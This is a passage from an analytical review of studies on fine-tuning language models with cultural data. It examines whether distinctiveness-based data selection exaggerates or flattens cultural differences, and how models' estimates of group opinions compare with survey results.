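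Annotators also judged one answer at a time, but caricature often depends on how frequently a trait appears across many answers. If a tenth of Koreans would mention a custom and a model mentions it every time, each answer on its own might deserve a 5. To catch the error, an annotator would need to compare many of the model's answers with answers from many Koreans.

CARDSet seems to avoid repeating the same stereotype. In sets of 1,000 examples per culture, GPT-4.1 counted about 2,000 distinct cultural points in a version of CARDSet and about 500 in CulturePark, a data set of simulated conversations between people from different cultures. Much of the difference arises because CARDSet's answers are about three times as long. Training on more varied data makes a model less likely to repeat a single fact about Korea, but the model could still keep bringing up Korea's many unusual features and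 rarely mention its ordinary ones.

### Telling China, Japan and Korea apart

Yao and colleagues also tested whether CAReDiO separates similar cultures. They trained Qwen models for China, Japan and Korea, then scored each model on all three countries' survey answers. They counted it as a success if a model scored much better on its own country than on the other two.

| Model trained for | Data | Score on own country | Average score on the other two | Gap |
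|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | CulturePark | 52.4 | 52.5 | −0.1 |
| China | CAReDiO | 53.9 | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| Japan | CulturePark | 53.4 | 47.5 | 5.9 |
| Japan | CAReDiO | 54.6 | 49.5 | 5.1 |
| Korea | CulturePark | 51.4 | 50.0 | 1.4 |
| Korea | CAReDiO | 52.5 | 45.4 | 7.1 |

The average gap was 5.3 points with CAReDiO and 2.4 with CulturePark. It grew most for the Korean model, mostly because that model agreed less with Chinese and Japanese answers. Its score on Korea was only one point higher than with CulturePark, and lower than the untrained model's 54.2. A model can therefore do better on this measure by agreeing less with Japanese answers, even if it doesn't agree more with Korean ones.

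A perfect model of Korea would give the most common Japanese answer whenever it is also the most common Korean answer, and a different answer otherwise. The correct gap is therefore the one between the real countries, and a wider gap is an error. Without knowing the real gap, we can't tell whether 7.1 points is too small or too large.

Yao and colleagues partly address this by separately scoring the questions where the neighbouring country's answer differs. A lower score on the neighbour's answer is desirable there, and the CAReDiO models averaged 31.9 per cent, compared with 34.8 for CulturePark. Yao and colleagues don't report results for questions where the two countries agree. If the trained models also moved away from the shared answer on those questions, they would have learned that Koreans and Japanese people differ in general, rather than which of their answers differ.

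Yao and colleagues' comparison of written answers has the same problem. On 200 questions from Prism, the Japanese and Korean models' answers had an average similarity to each other of 0.68 when the models were trained on CAReDiO data and 0.73 when they were trained on CulturePark data, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Yao and colleagues treat the lower figure as better, but they don't report how similar the answers of actual Japanese and Korean people would be.

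### Evidence from whole distributions

The best evidence against the worry about caricature comes from the first version of CAReDiO. Yao and colleagues scored models on GlobalOpinionQA by comparing the probability a model gave each option with the share of people in the country who chose it. A perfect match scores 100, and the score falls as the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, increases.

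| Starting model | Untrained | Told the country | CAReDiO, ranked by cluster size | CAReDiO, ranked by test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.40 | 79.32 | 81.28 | 80.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.25 | 82.20 | 84.84 | 85.24 |

These are averages for Britain, China, South Korea, India and Singapore. Unlike top-answer accuracy, this score would change if a minority view grew from 10 to 38 per cent. Training brought both models closer to the real distributions, and closer than an instruction alone did. Training on data selected partly for distinctiveness therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's picture of a country worse overall.

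Two things limit what follows from this. First, the original version scored representativeness differently. It grouped similar examples and, in one variant, gave higher scores to those from larger groups, which is closer to typicality than to a likelihood ratio. In the other variant, examples scored higher if showing them to a model helped it answer questions about the culture. Yao and colleagues then multiplied this score by a distinctiveness score. In the running example, multiplying prevalence by the likelihood ratio gives A 52.9 and C 50, so A narrowly wins. Second, the revised method, whose formula favours C more strongly, didn't get the same test, because Yao and colleagues switched GlobalOpinionQA to top-answer accuracy for the 2026 version. They also removed its World Values Survey questions, reasonably, because some rival data sets had used them for training.

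The other limit of a distance is that it doesn't show whether a model underestimates or overestimates an answer. Suppose the true figure for C is 10 per cent in G and 2 per cent in not-G, and a model gives C 2 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, it scores 84.9. If training raises C to 20 per cent, at A's expense, the score improves to 87.5, although the model has gone from underestimating C by 8 points to overestimating it by 10, an exaggeration coefficient of 1.25. The gain of 2.6 points is close to the gains of 2.9 and 3.6 that Yao and colleagues found with examples ranked by cluster size. Their results could therefore come from models that still underestimated the true figures, models that overestimated them, or models that did each on different questions.

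Other distance measures have the same limitation. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use one that accounts for the order of the answer options, so that confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "strongly disagree". They fine-tuned each model on the five demographic groups whose answers it matched worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, the distance fell by 16.8 per cent and the match improved for all five groups. But afterwards the groups that Bielik matched worst had changed entirely, from American ones to elderly Chinese ones. An average distance can hide which groups a model still matches poorly, as well as the direction of the error.

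### Selecting answers that change when a culture is named

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) developed CultureSPA, a simpler method that compares a model's answers for each country with its default answers. Starting from 260 World Values Survey questions, they had Llama-3-8B write about 13,000 more. The model answered each question normally, and again as a person from each of 18 countries. When naming the country changed the answer, they kept the question and the new answer as a training example. This happened in about 27 per cent of cases, giving 62,127 examples. Answers changed more often for Asian and African countries than for Western ones, and least often for the United States.

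Contrasting a culture with the model's default makes sense if the aim is to correct that default, but CultureSPA's rule discards any answer the two share. If the model answers A by default, its training examples for this question can only be Bs and Cs. Since A is the most common answer in G, CultureSPA would either skip the question or teach the wrong answer.

The benefits of training still slightly outweighed such errors in the experiments. Xu and colleagues scored the model on how close its answers were to each country's majority answer. The average score was 66.22 when they only named the country and 67.29 after training. Scores rose in 14 of the 18 countries and fell in Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand. The average reached 68.01 when they also asked the model to consider how the cultures relate to one another while writing the training answers.

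As a control, Xu and colleagues also trained models on the same number of examples chosen in other ways. Examples where the answer hadn't changed helped with a few countries that the model already favoured, including Canada and Britain, but made it clearly worse on Asian and African ones. Randomly chosen examples helped across cultures, but examples where the answer had changed helped most, at least by this score. Xu and colleagues suggest that answers that stay the same whatever the country are more likely to reflect the model's bias, while those that change are more likely to be accurate.

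That is plausible for a model with a strong Western default, but the method doesn't check the answers it keeps against any outside source. If the model already stereotypes Nigeria, naming Nigeria will produce stereotyped answers, and CultureSPA will select them. A score based on majority answers would reveal this only where the stereotype replaced the majority view.

Xu and colleagues come close to testing for exaggerated differences. For each pair of countries, they calculated how similar the model's answers were and how similar the survey answers were, then correlated the two sets of figures. Training strengthened the correlation and made the groups of similar countries clearer. But a correlation can't detect inflated differences, a limitation that also applies when correlations are used to measure the accuracy of human stereotypes.

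In the first version of their work, Yao and colleagues tried CultureSPA on Qwen. It scored 83.89 on matching whole distributions of survey answers, which was better than naming the country in the prompt and only a point below their own method. But the quality of its written answers on another test fell from 4.26 to 2.76 out of 5. Fitting a survey is a different skill from writing well about a culture, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

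### Preference training on cultural data

According to the earlier formulas, if contrastive training produces caricature, the effect should be strongest in preference training. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO and with KTO, a related method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on between 10 and 100 per cent of a set of Arabic cultural preferences. A comparison that held the amount of data constant suggested that the cultural preferences themselves helped, not just the extra examples. But the scores come from multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English, so they measure whether the model picks the preferred option, not how often it would attribute a view to Arabs.

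*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models, which score other models' answers, to reflect the preferences of cultural communities in seven countries. It tests each community's preferences separately to check for excessive bias towards any one community, and reports that weighting the training data reduces this bias. The check concerns fairness between communities, so a reward model could pass it and still give its highest scores to answers that exaggerate each community's distinctive traits.

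### The missing measurement

None of these experiments compares the size of cultural differences in a trained model with their real size. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a suitable ratio, *bias amplification*, which is the distance between two groups in a model's answers divided by the distance between the same groups in people's answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model exaggerates the difference. They apply it to models given a demographic profile in the prompt, including two that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned, but not to models trained on cultural data.

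In the running example, eight points separate G from not-G. If a model gave G's answers the shares produced by selection in proportion to the ratio, and got not-G right, its gap would be 35.6 points, or 4.45 times the real gap. Its top-answer accuracy would still be perfect. The gap ratio isn't enough by itself, because it would be 1 for a model that swapped the two groups' answers. The exaggeration coefficient would be −1 for both groups in that case, which would reveal the error.

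A good test would therefore record how common each answer is in both cultures and the probability the model assigns to it before and after training, including on questions where the cultures agree. It would also need the control Xu and colleagues used, a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, because fine-tuning of any kind can reduce the variety of a model's answers, as Zhang and colleagues found.

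The test wouldn't require a new survey. GlobalOpinionQA already contains the share of people in each country who chose each option, and Yao and colleagues calculated their models' probabilities for the same options in the first version of CAReDiO. They used these numbers to measure how far each model was from the survey responses, and could use them again to find the direction of the difference.

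## Experiments that fine-tune models on other cultural data

Experiments with cultural data that nobody selected for distinctiveness show what fine-tuning does by itself. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Jordan, Bolivia and New Zealand. They used 20 respondents' answers to 31 questions from each country and worded each question in three ways, which gave 24,324 training examples. They then asked the models to answer the same questions in the role of 80 other people from each country, using prompts that gave each person's region, age, sex, education, class and marital status.

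The alignment score measures how close each answer is to that of the real person described, and the diversity score measures how much a model's answers differ for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100. Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell sharply.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after | Gave the most common human answer, before | The same, after |
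|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | | 3.61 | | 50.0% | |

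"Options used" is the average number of different answers a model gave to a question across everyone it simulated. After training, Qwen2.5 chose the same answer to any given question for nearly everyone it simulated in all 14 countries. Western respondents in the training data didn't cause this loss of diversity. When Zhang and colleagues left out the United States and Australia, diversity fell even further in four of the six models, and Gemma's score dropped to 0.5.

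### Countries that become alike

Disagreement among compatriots can raise the diversity score, but a low score still proves that the countries have become alike. On a question with unordered options, the gap between two groups can't exceed the chance that a random member of one disagrees with a random member of the other. On an ordered scale, the two averages can't be further apart than the typical distance between two people, one from each group. A score of 5 therefore limits the average difference between countries to about 5 points, surely far too little for countries as different as Nigeria and New Zealand.

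This is mostly the opposite of caricature. If the models had caricatured each culture by giving its most distinctive answer, they would have lost the variety within countries but scored high on diversity.

A model can still overstate how common a minority view is while giving similar answers for different countries. When asked how often they attend religious services, 39 per cent of people chose the last of seven options, and so did most of the trained models' answers. But Qwen3, when trained without the American and Australian answers, chose the first option most often, even where only 6 per cent of people had chosen it.

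Some of the diversity lost in training may have been caricature, in the form of exaggerated role-play. The prompt instructed the models to convince readers that the answers came from the person described. In the running example, that goal favours C, the distinctive answer. The diversity score can't separate exaggeration from real differences, because it measures only how much the model's answers differ from one another.

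### What the scores and settings can explain

Uniform answers raise the alignment score. A model that drew its answers at random from G's true shares would match a random member of G 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while one that always answered A would match 60 per cent of the time. Uniform answers probably raised the score in the experiment too. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, agreement between two people from different countries is 62.1, and agreement between compatriots is presumably slightly higher. A model that imitated each country's true spread of opinion would score about the same as two compatriots. Mistral scored 69.9 after training without American and Australian answers, which is easier to reach by giving safe answers than by reproducing the spread.

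The partial credit for near misses explains much less. On a four-point scale, answers one step apart count as a third of a disagreement, so a diversity score of 10 could mean that answers differed by one step 30 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too quick to infer that the trained models had a more than 90 per cent chance of giving identical answers. But they scored the real respondents by the same rule, and the number of options used also fell, which the rule can't explain.

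Decoding, the way a model turns its probabilities into an answer, is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so a model always gave its most probable answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model of G and not-G would then score 0 for diversity, because A is the most common answer in both groups. Training did have an effect, since the untrained models gave more varied answers under the same setting, but we can't tell from the chosen answers whether it made the underlying probabilities less varied.

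They do show that the trained models weren't calibrated. If a calibrated model gives everyone the same answer, that answer is the most common one. Qwen2.5 gave nearly everyone the same answer, but 44 per cent of the time it wasn't the most common one.

Zhang and colleagues report one such miss, on a question about how much people trust those of another nationality. "Somewhat" was the answer of 53.8 per cent of people, but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose an option close to most human opinions. That wouldn't have improved the models' scores even under the paper's scoring rule, because an answer that more than half of people give always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward near misses either. A simpler possible explanation is that the figures describe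 a small group, for whom the models gave an answer that was more common in the training data as a whole. The reported shares of 53.8, 26.9 and 15.4 per cent are exactly what 14, 7 and 4 people out of 26 would produce.

The small amount of data could also have contributed to the flattening. With 20 respondents per country, the difference between two countries' shares has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so a model can't reliably learn a real gap of 8 points. Treating all countries alike would be reasonable with so little data. Zhang and colleagues also chose respondents to get varied answers, which may have shifted the proportions. They didn't repeat the experiment with more respondents, so how much of the flattening would remain is unknown. Reading the models' probabilities directly, as Yao and colleagues did for the first version of CAReDiO, would show how much of it is due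 to decoding.

Alignment can also worsen for some groups even when it improves on average. Zhang and colleagues examined a group of Nigerians whom the models matched poorly. After training on all 14 countries, the alignment score for this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in Qwen2.5 but rose in three of the six models. After training without the United States and Australia, it fell in all six. Including Western respondents in the training data therefore seems to have helped the models represent these Nigerians, though Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

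### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest a cause inside the networks. Earlier research found that training favours *low-rank* solutions, in which a network's internal activity varies along only a few independent directions. They propose that the initial training on huge amounts of text uses most of the available directions, leaving too few for fine-tuning to represent the less prominent cultural distinctions.

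To look for signs of this, the researchers listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and combined the lists. After training, most models still used fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons on their original list. There were usually less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons on the original list, and only a quarter as many in Qwen2.5.

These results fit the hypothesis, but Zhang and colleagues offer them as an interpretation, not as rigorous causal proof. A model that gives everyone the same answer would probably use fewer neurons whatever the reason, so the narrow activity could result from the flattening. The number of neurons is also only a rough proxy for rank. A more direct test would vary how much of the network can change during fine-tuning and check whether the variety of answers changes with it.

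### Preference training and randomness

Preference training may also flatten models, and the evidence for this doesn't rely on zero temperature. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared 7-billion-parameter models with and without preference training. They asked each simulated person twice what colour they associated with each of 199 words. If each individual's two answers are similar but individuals differ from one another, the population holds different concepts. If one individual's two answers differ as much as answers from two individuals, everyone is effectively drawing from the same distribution. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of each.

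Preference training slightly reduced diversity in both tasks. It lowered models' scores on the colour measure by about 0.5, compared with a score of 15.8 for real people. It also lowered the probability of more than one concept by about 8 percentage points. Gemma was a partial exception. The comparison is rough because the paired models differed in more than preference training, and because Murthy and colleagues had to drop some models that gave too many invalid answers.

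Their results make it unlikely that a higher temperature would repair the flattening that Zhang and colleagues found, though it might improve the diversity score. Raising the temperature as high as 2 barely increased diversity in the colour task and slightly reduced it in the similarity task. Describing different people in the prompt helped less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences. In the similarity task, simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely formed coherent points of view. People's concepts of politicians also vary more than their concepts of animals, but the models generally failed to reproduce this pattern.

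Murthy and colleagues tested variety among people in the United States, not differences between countries. Their study is evidence of flattening within a group, but it gives no reason to expect that preference training on contrasting cultural answers would make a model's answers for different cultures more alike.

### Which properties of the data matter

Developers who select data for distinctiveness may also change its vocabulary, length and range of topics. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such properties by training 160 models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data. They used 9 to 13 data sets per language, ranging from exam questions to news and social media. For each data set they calculated ten measures, such as how wide its vocabulary was and how similar its texts were in meaning, and combined these into three scores.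 They then compared the scores with the models' results on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

Many of the correlations were strong, but they differed between models, sometimes in direction. With nine data sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and among so many comparisons some will do so by chance. Masoud and colleagues therefore treat the correlations as descriptive.

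They then ran a better test, in Arabic only. From each of several data sets, they took about 2,000 examples with high values of one of three scores, 2,000 with low values and 2,000 at random, and trained a separate model on each set. Selecting for a rich and varied vocabulary beat random selection for all three starting models. Selecting on the other two scores, which mostly reflected similarity of meaning and surface variety, often did worse than random. For example, Mistral improved with low values of the first of these two scores and got worse with high values, while a DeepSeek model got worse with both.

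This complicates the evidence for distinctive data. CARDSet's answers were longer and covered more points than those in the data sets it was compared with, so some of CAReDiO's advantage could come from richer language rather than distinctiveness. A fair comparison would match the data sets on vocabulary and length. Rich vocabulary also doesn't guarantee a range of opinions, because a thousand well-written essays could all defend the same view. Masoud and colleagues measured performance on cultural tests, so their results don't show whether any method of selecting data changed how often models attributed a trait to a culture.

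### Traits that were never in the data

Training on a few cultural traits could also change what a model believes about others. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on outdated bird names makes a model behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) list this among several cases of "weird generalization" in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, along with a data set that gave a model a pro-Israel slant. They automated the search for such effects and found 6,575 data sets that read like ordinary training material but changed a model's behaviour on other subjects. Most had only about 150 examples. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data sets identified a resulting behaviour in 63 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Human reviewers of cultural training data might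 therefore miss such side effects.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come close to fine-tuning on cultural data in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that attributed certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, to a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that attributed the same tastes to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those tastes. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect. So how a model generalizes from a narrow preference depends partly on what it already associates with that preference.

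A language model's associations with real cultures come mostly from its original training text, and some are stereotypes. *Thousand-dimensional structure* summarises one proposed mechanism by which fine-tuning could bring these out, the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues. In this account, a language model first learns from text what many kinds of people are like, and later training makes it more like whichever kinds fit the new examples, in their other traits too.

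An invented extension of the running example shows how this could spread a caricature. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a fifth of G are traditional and give answer C 40 per cent of the time, while the rest give it 2.5 per cent of the time, which makes 10 per cent overall. It has also learned that 70 per cent of the traditional people and 20 per cent of the others have a further trait, D, so 30 per cent of G have it. The developer then selects training data in proportion to the likelihood ratio, which raises the share of C in the data to 37.6 per cent. If the model can fit this figure only by changing the proportion of G it treats as traditional, that proportion has to rise to 94 per cent. Its estimate of D then rises from 30 to 67 per cent, although no training example mentions D. With unselected data, both the proportion and the estimate would stay correct.

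A real model could instead learn to say C more often and leave everything else unchanged. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic's interpretability team has found that efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is compatible with the other findings, because Ye and colleagues searched for data with side effects and Li and colleagues wrote documents to steer what the model would infer. Their experiments therefore show that traits can spread, but not how often they do.

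The form of the data may affect how far its effects generalise. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training Claude on documents about its principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour on tests very unlike the training data, while demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. If the same holds for cultures, the effects of training on essays that explain a custom by a people's underlying values, like many in CARDSet, should generalise further than those of training on the bare survey answers that Zhang and colleagues used.

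Japan would be a good test case, given the collectivist advice that Jeripity Venkata found. Researchers could train one model on examples of Japanese etiquette and another on an equal number of examples from unrelated subjects, then ask both for advice on divorce. If the etiquette examples made the advice more collectivist, training on them would have strengthened a stereotype they didn't contain.

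## Tests of models asked to estimate what groups believe

Jeoung and colleagues have already made this kind of measurement for political parties rather than cultures, without varying the training data. They calculated the exaggeration coefficient, g, for six language models released by 2024. The models placed the Republican and Democratic parties on ten issues from the American National Election Survey, nine of which use a seven-point scale. The models also estimated each side's answers to 30 questions about morality, which 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats had answered for themselves. Higher scores always meant more typically Republican answers.

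| Who estimated | g on the election survey (standard deviation) | g on the moral questionnaire (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| People | 0.44 (1.16) | Not measured |

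On the election survey, every model exaggerated more than people did. On the moral questionnaire, most models exaggerated less than people, and Llama 3 8B understated the difference. But g varied so much from topic to topic that most of its standard deviations are larger than its averages.

Much of this variation comes from dividing by small gaps between the parties. On women's rights, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. People overestimated the Republican average by less than a point, but dividing that error by the 0.27-point gap gives a g of 3.26. Without this topic and abortion, people's average g would be about zero. The published coefficients cover only Republicans, so they don't measure errors about Democrats.

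The believed gap between the parties is a steadier measure. These are the averages over the nine seven-point issues:

| Source | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters placing themselves | 4.53 | 3.40 | 1.13 |
| People placing the parties | 4.65 | 3.13 | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 70B placing the parties | 4.93 | 2.78 | 2.15 |
| GPT-3.5 placing the parties | 6.07 | 2.38 | 3.70 |

GPT-3.5 estimated the gap between the two parties' voters at more than three times its real size, while people overestimated it by about a third. Llama 2's overall estimate was nearly twice the real gap, but it put both parties at exactly 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes, where their voters differ by half a point.

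Part of this may not be exaggeration, since the parties may stand further apart than their voters. But the people who guessed also placed the parties, so this can't explain why the models' gaps were wider than the people's. Those wider gaps might come from a difference in dates, because the survey figures appear to pool several decades (they include more than 17,000 Republicans on one issue) and the prompts named no year. A model that described the parties of the 2020s would place them further apart than someone who answered in the 1980s, and both could be accurate.

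### Whether distinctive answers cause the error

Jeoung and colleagues also tried to measure how far the models relied on representative answers. Their equation for Republicans is

estimated mean = true mean + ε × (R − 1),

where R is the share of Republicans who gave the two most distinctively Republican answers, divided by the share of Democrats who gave them. For Democrats the last term is subtracted. A positive ε (epsilon) is supposed to show reliance on those answers. On the election survey it ran from −0.84 to 1.50 for Republicans and from 0.92 to 4.00 for Democrats, with standard deviations of up to 8.83. On the moral questionnaire the only negative average was Llama 3 8B's for Republicans.

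The sign of ε adds little information beyond g. R is above 1 whenever the groups differ, so on any single topic ε for Republicans is positive exactly when g is. The negative averages are also doubtful, since GPT-4's is −0.08 even though its figures for the individual topics are all positive.

The evidence would be stronger if models made larger errors where a group's most distinctive answer is further from its most common one. Jeoung and colleagues provide one such comparison. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive Republican answer, and GPT-3.5 overestimated the Republican average by 0.89 points. On defence spending, the most common answer was 4 and the most distinctive was 6, and GPT-3.5 overestimated the average by 2.01 points. The other three models in the comparison also made larger errors on defence. Bordalo and colleagues' theory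 predicts this pattern, but two topics are too few to establish it.

### Prompts that warn about the bias

People can sometimes correct a bias once they know about it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts on the models. One explained the representativeness heuristic before asking the question, another asked for reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked for a revision. They measured the effect with κ (kappa), which is

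model's likelihood ratio for its most distinctive answer ÷ true share of the group that gives that answer.

On the election survey, GPT-4's κ fell from 114.7 to 26.7 with the warning, to 32.7 with the request for reasons and to 25.4 with the revision. Voters' own answers had a κ of 17.8. On the moral questionnaire, GPT-4's κ fell from 157.4 to between 18.5 and 48.9, compared with 23.3 for voters.

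These falls may come from a difference in how many times GPT-4 answered each prompt. GPT-4 usually gave the same answer each time, and Jeoung and colleagues added one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. If GPT-4 placed Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never placed Democrats there, the ratio would be 21 to 1. With only five runs, the same answers would give 6 to 1, which is 3.5 times smaller. On four of the ten topics, GPT-4's κ fell by a factor of 3.5 with both the warning and the request for reasons. Jeoung and colleagues report 20 runs for their analysis, but if they ran the new prompts only five times, κ would have fallen this much even if the prompts had not changed GPT-4's answers.

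A lower κ isn't always better. Before the warning, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 had a κ of about 11 on the election survey, below the voters' figure, yet both exaggerated Republican positions by the other measure. The warning raised Llama 3's κ to 16.9. To find out whether the warning helps, researchers would need to compare the models' average estimates with the true averages before and after the warning.

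### Newer models and larger gaps

The six models are now old, but newer models still exaggerate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models on ten questions from an American social survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Each model received a real respondent's demographic profile and answered as that person.

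For each question, Chen and colleagues compared the groups with the largest and smallest shares of people at the high end of the scale. The gap in Sonnet's estimates was typically 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. Across all four models, the median ratio ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. In one case, the real gap between people with different levels of education was less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but the model estimated a gap of 74 points. Larger models were no better, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku.

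Chance explains some of the inflation. The models answered for only about 100 people per question, while the real shares came from the full surveys. If five groups of 20 people were drawn from a population split evenly, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 26 points. Chance can't explain a gap of 74 points, but it makes the medians less certain.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent. This measure does not separate caricature from flattening, because it rises both when a model exaggerates the differences between groups and when it makes the members of each group too alike.

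A model that gives one answer per person can make both errors, overstating some differences between groups and erasing others, even if its estimates of what each group believes are accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another agree with a statement. If the model always gives each group's more common answer, everyone in the first group will agree and everyone in the second will disagree, so a gap of 15 points becomes one of 100. In the running example, always giving the most common answer hides the difference between the groups, because that answer is A in both.

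That doesn't fully explain the excess, which by Chen and colleagues' measure remained when the models gave a percentage for each answer. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated Americans are more polarised than real ones and less varied within each party, and that adding noise to their answers doesn't fix this. Exaggeration also appears in simulated friendships. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave Democratic voters more contact with Democrats, and Republican voters less, than survey respondents report.

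### Errors with no kernel of truth

Many of the group differences that models produce aren't exaggerations of real ones. In 72 per cent of Chen and colleagues' comparisons using the World Values Survey, Sonnet made the wrong group the most extreme. In 28 per cent, the real groups differed by 10 points or less, but Sonnet's estimates for them differed by at least 25.

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, found that adults under 35 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden are lonelier than those aged 65 or over, contrary to the common image of lonely old people. They asked three models to answer a loneliness questionnaire as a younger or an older resident. In a separate condition, the models estimated how a whole age group's scores were distributed. The table gives the Italian averages for two of the models, on a scale from 3 to 9.

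| Source | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 or over | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, answering as a resident | 5.33 | 5.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the distribution | 4.95 | 4.10 | −0.85 |
| Mistral Small 4, answering as a resident | 4.80 | 6.03 | 1.23 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating the distribution | 4.74 | 4.78 | 0.05 |

For older Italians, GPT-5.6 Terra's role-play gives a g of about −2. A g of −1 would mean the model portrayed them as being as lonely as the young, so −2 means it reversed the difference between the age groups while keeping it about the same size. Its direct estimates were nearly perfect, so it had the right information but didn't use it in the role-play. The third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got the direction of the age difference right in all four countries, although it portrayed both age groups as less lonely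 than they are.

These results depend heavily on wording. For Sweden, GPT-5.6 Terra's age gap ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across three slightly different introductions. Li and colleagues note that the errors fit the stereotype of lonely old people, but that their design can't confirm that the stereotype caused them.

### Acting as someone or predicting their answer

Direct estimates also work better on topics other than loneliness. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 84 policy questions for 20 American groups. When it played one person at a time, its answers varied far less than the group's real answers. When it estimated the percentages directly, they varied slightly too much, but the error was a tenth as large. The direct estimates were also closer to the group's true average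 in 73 per cent of cases.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on 101 World Values Survey questions. One told the model to answer as if it came from a country, and the other asked how someone from there would answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4's distance from the country's answers was 0.34 with no country named, 0.31 when it played a resident and 0.27 when it predicted a resident's answers. Predicting also worked better than role-playing for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

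GPT-5.4's predictions erred in several directions. It ranked countries by religiosity roughly correctly. But it exaggerated how far Argentina and Canada exceed the world average in support for gender equality, and understated how far Britain does. It missed China's unusually high trust in institutions. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. A single coefficient for "culture" would average these errors and could come out near zero.

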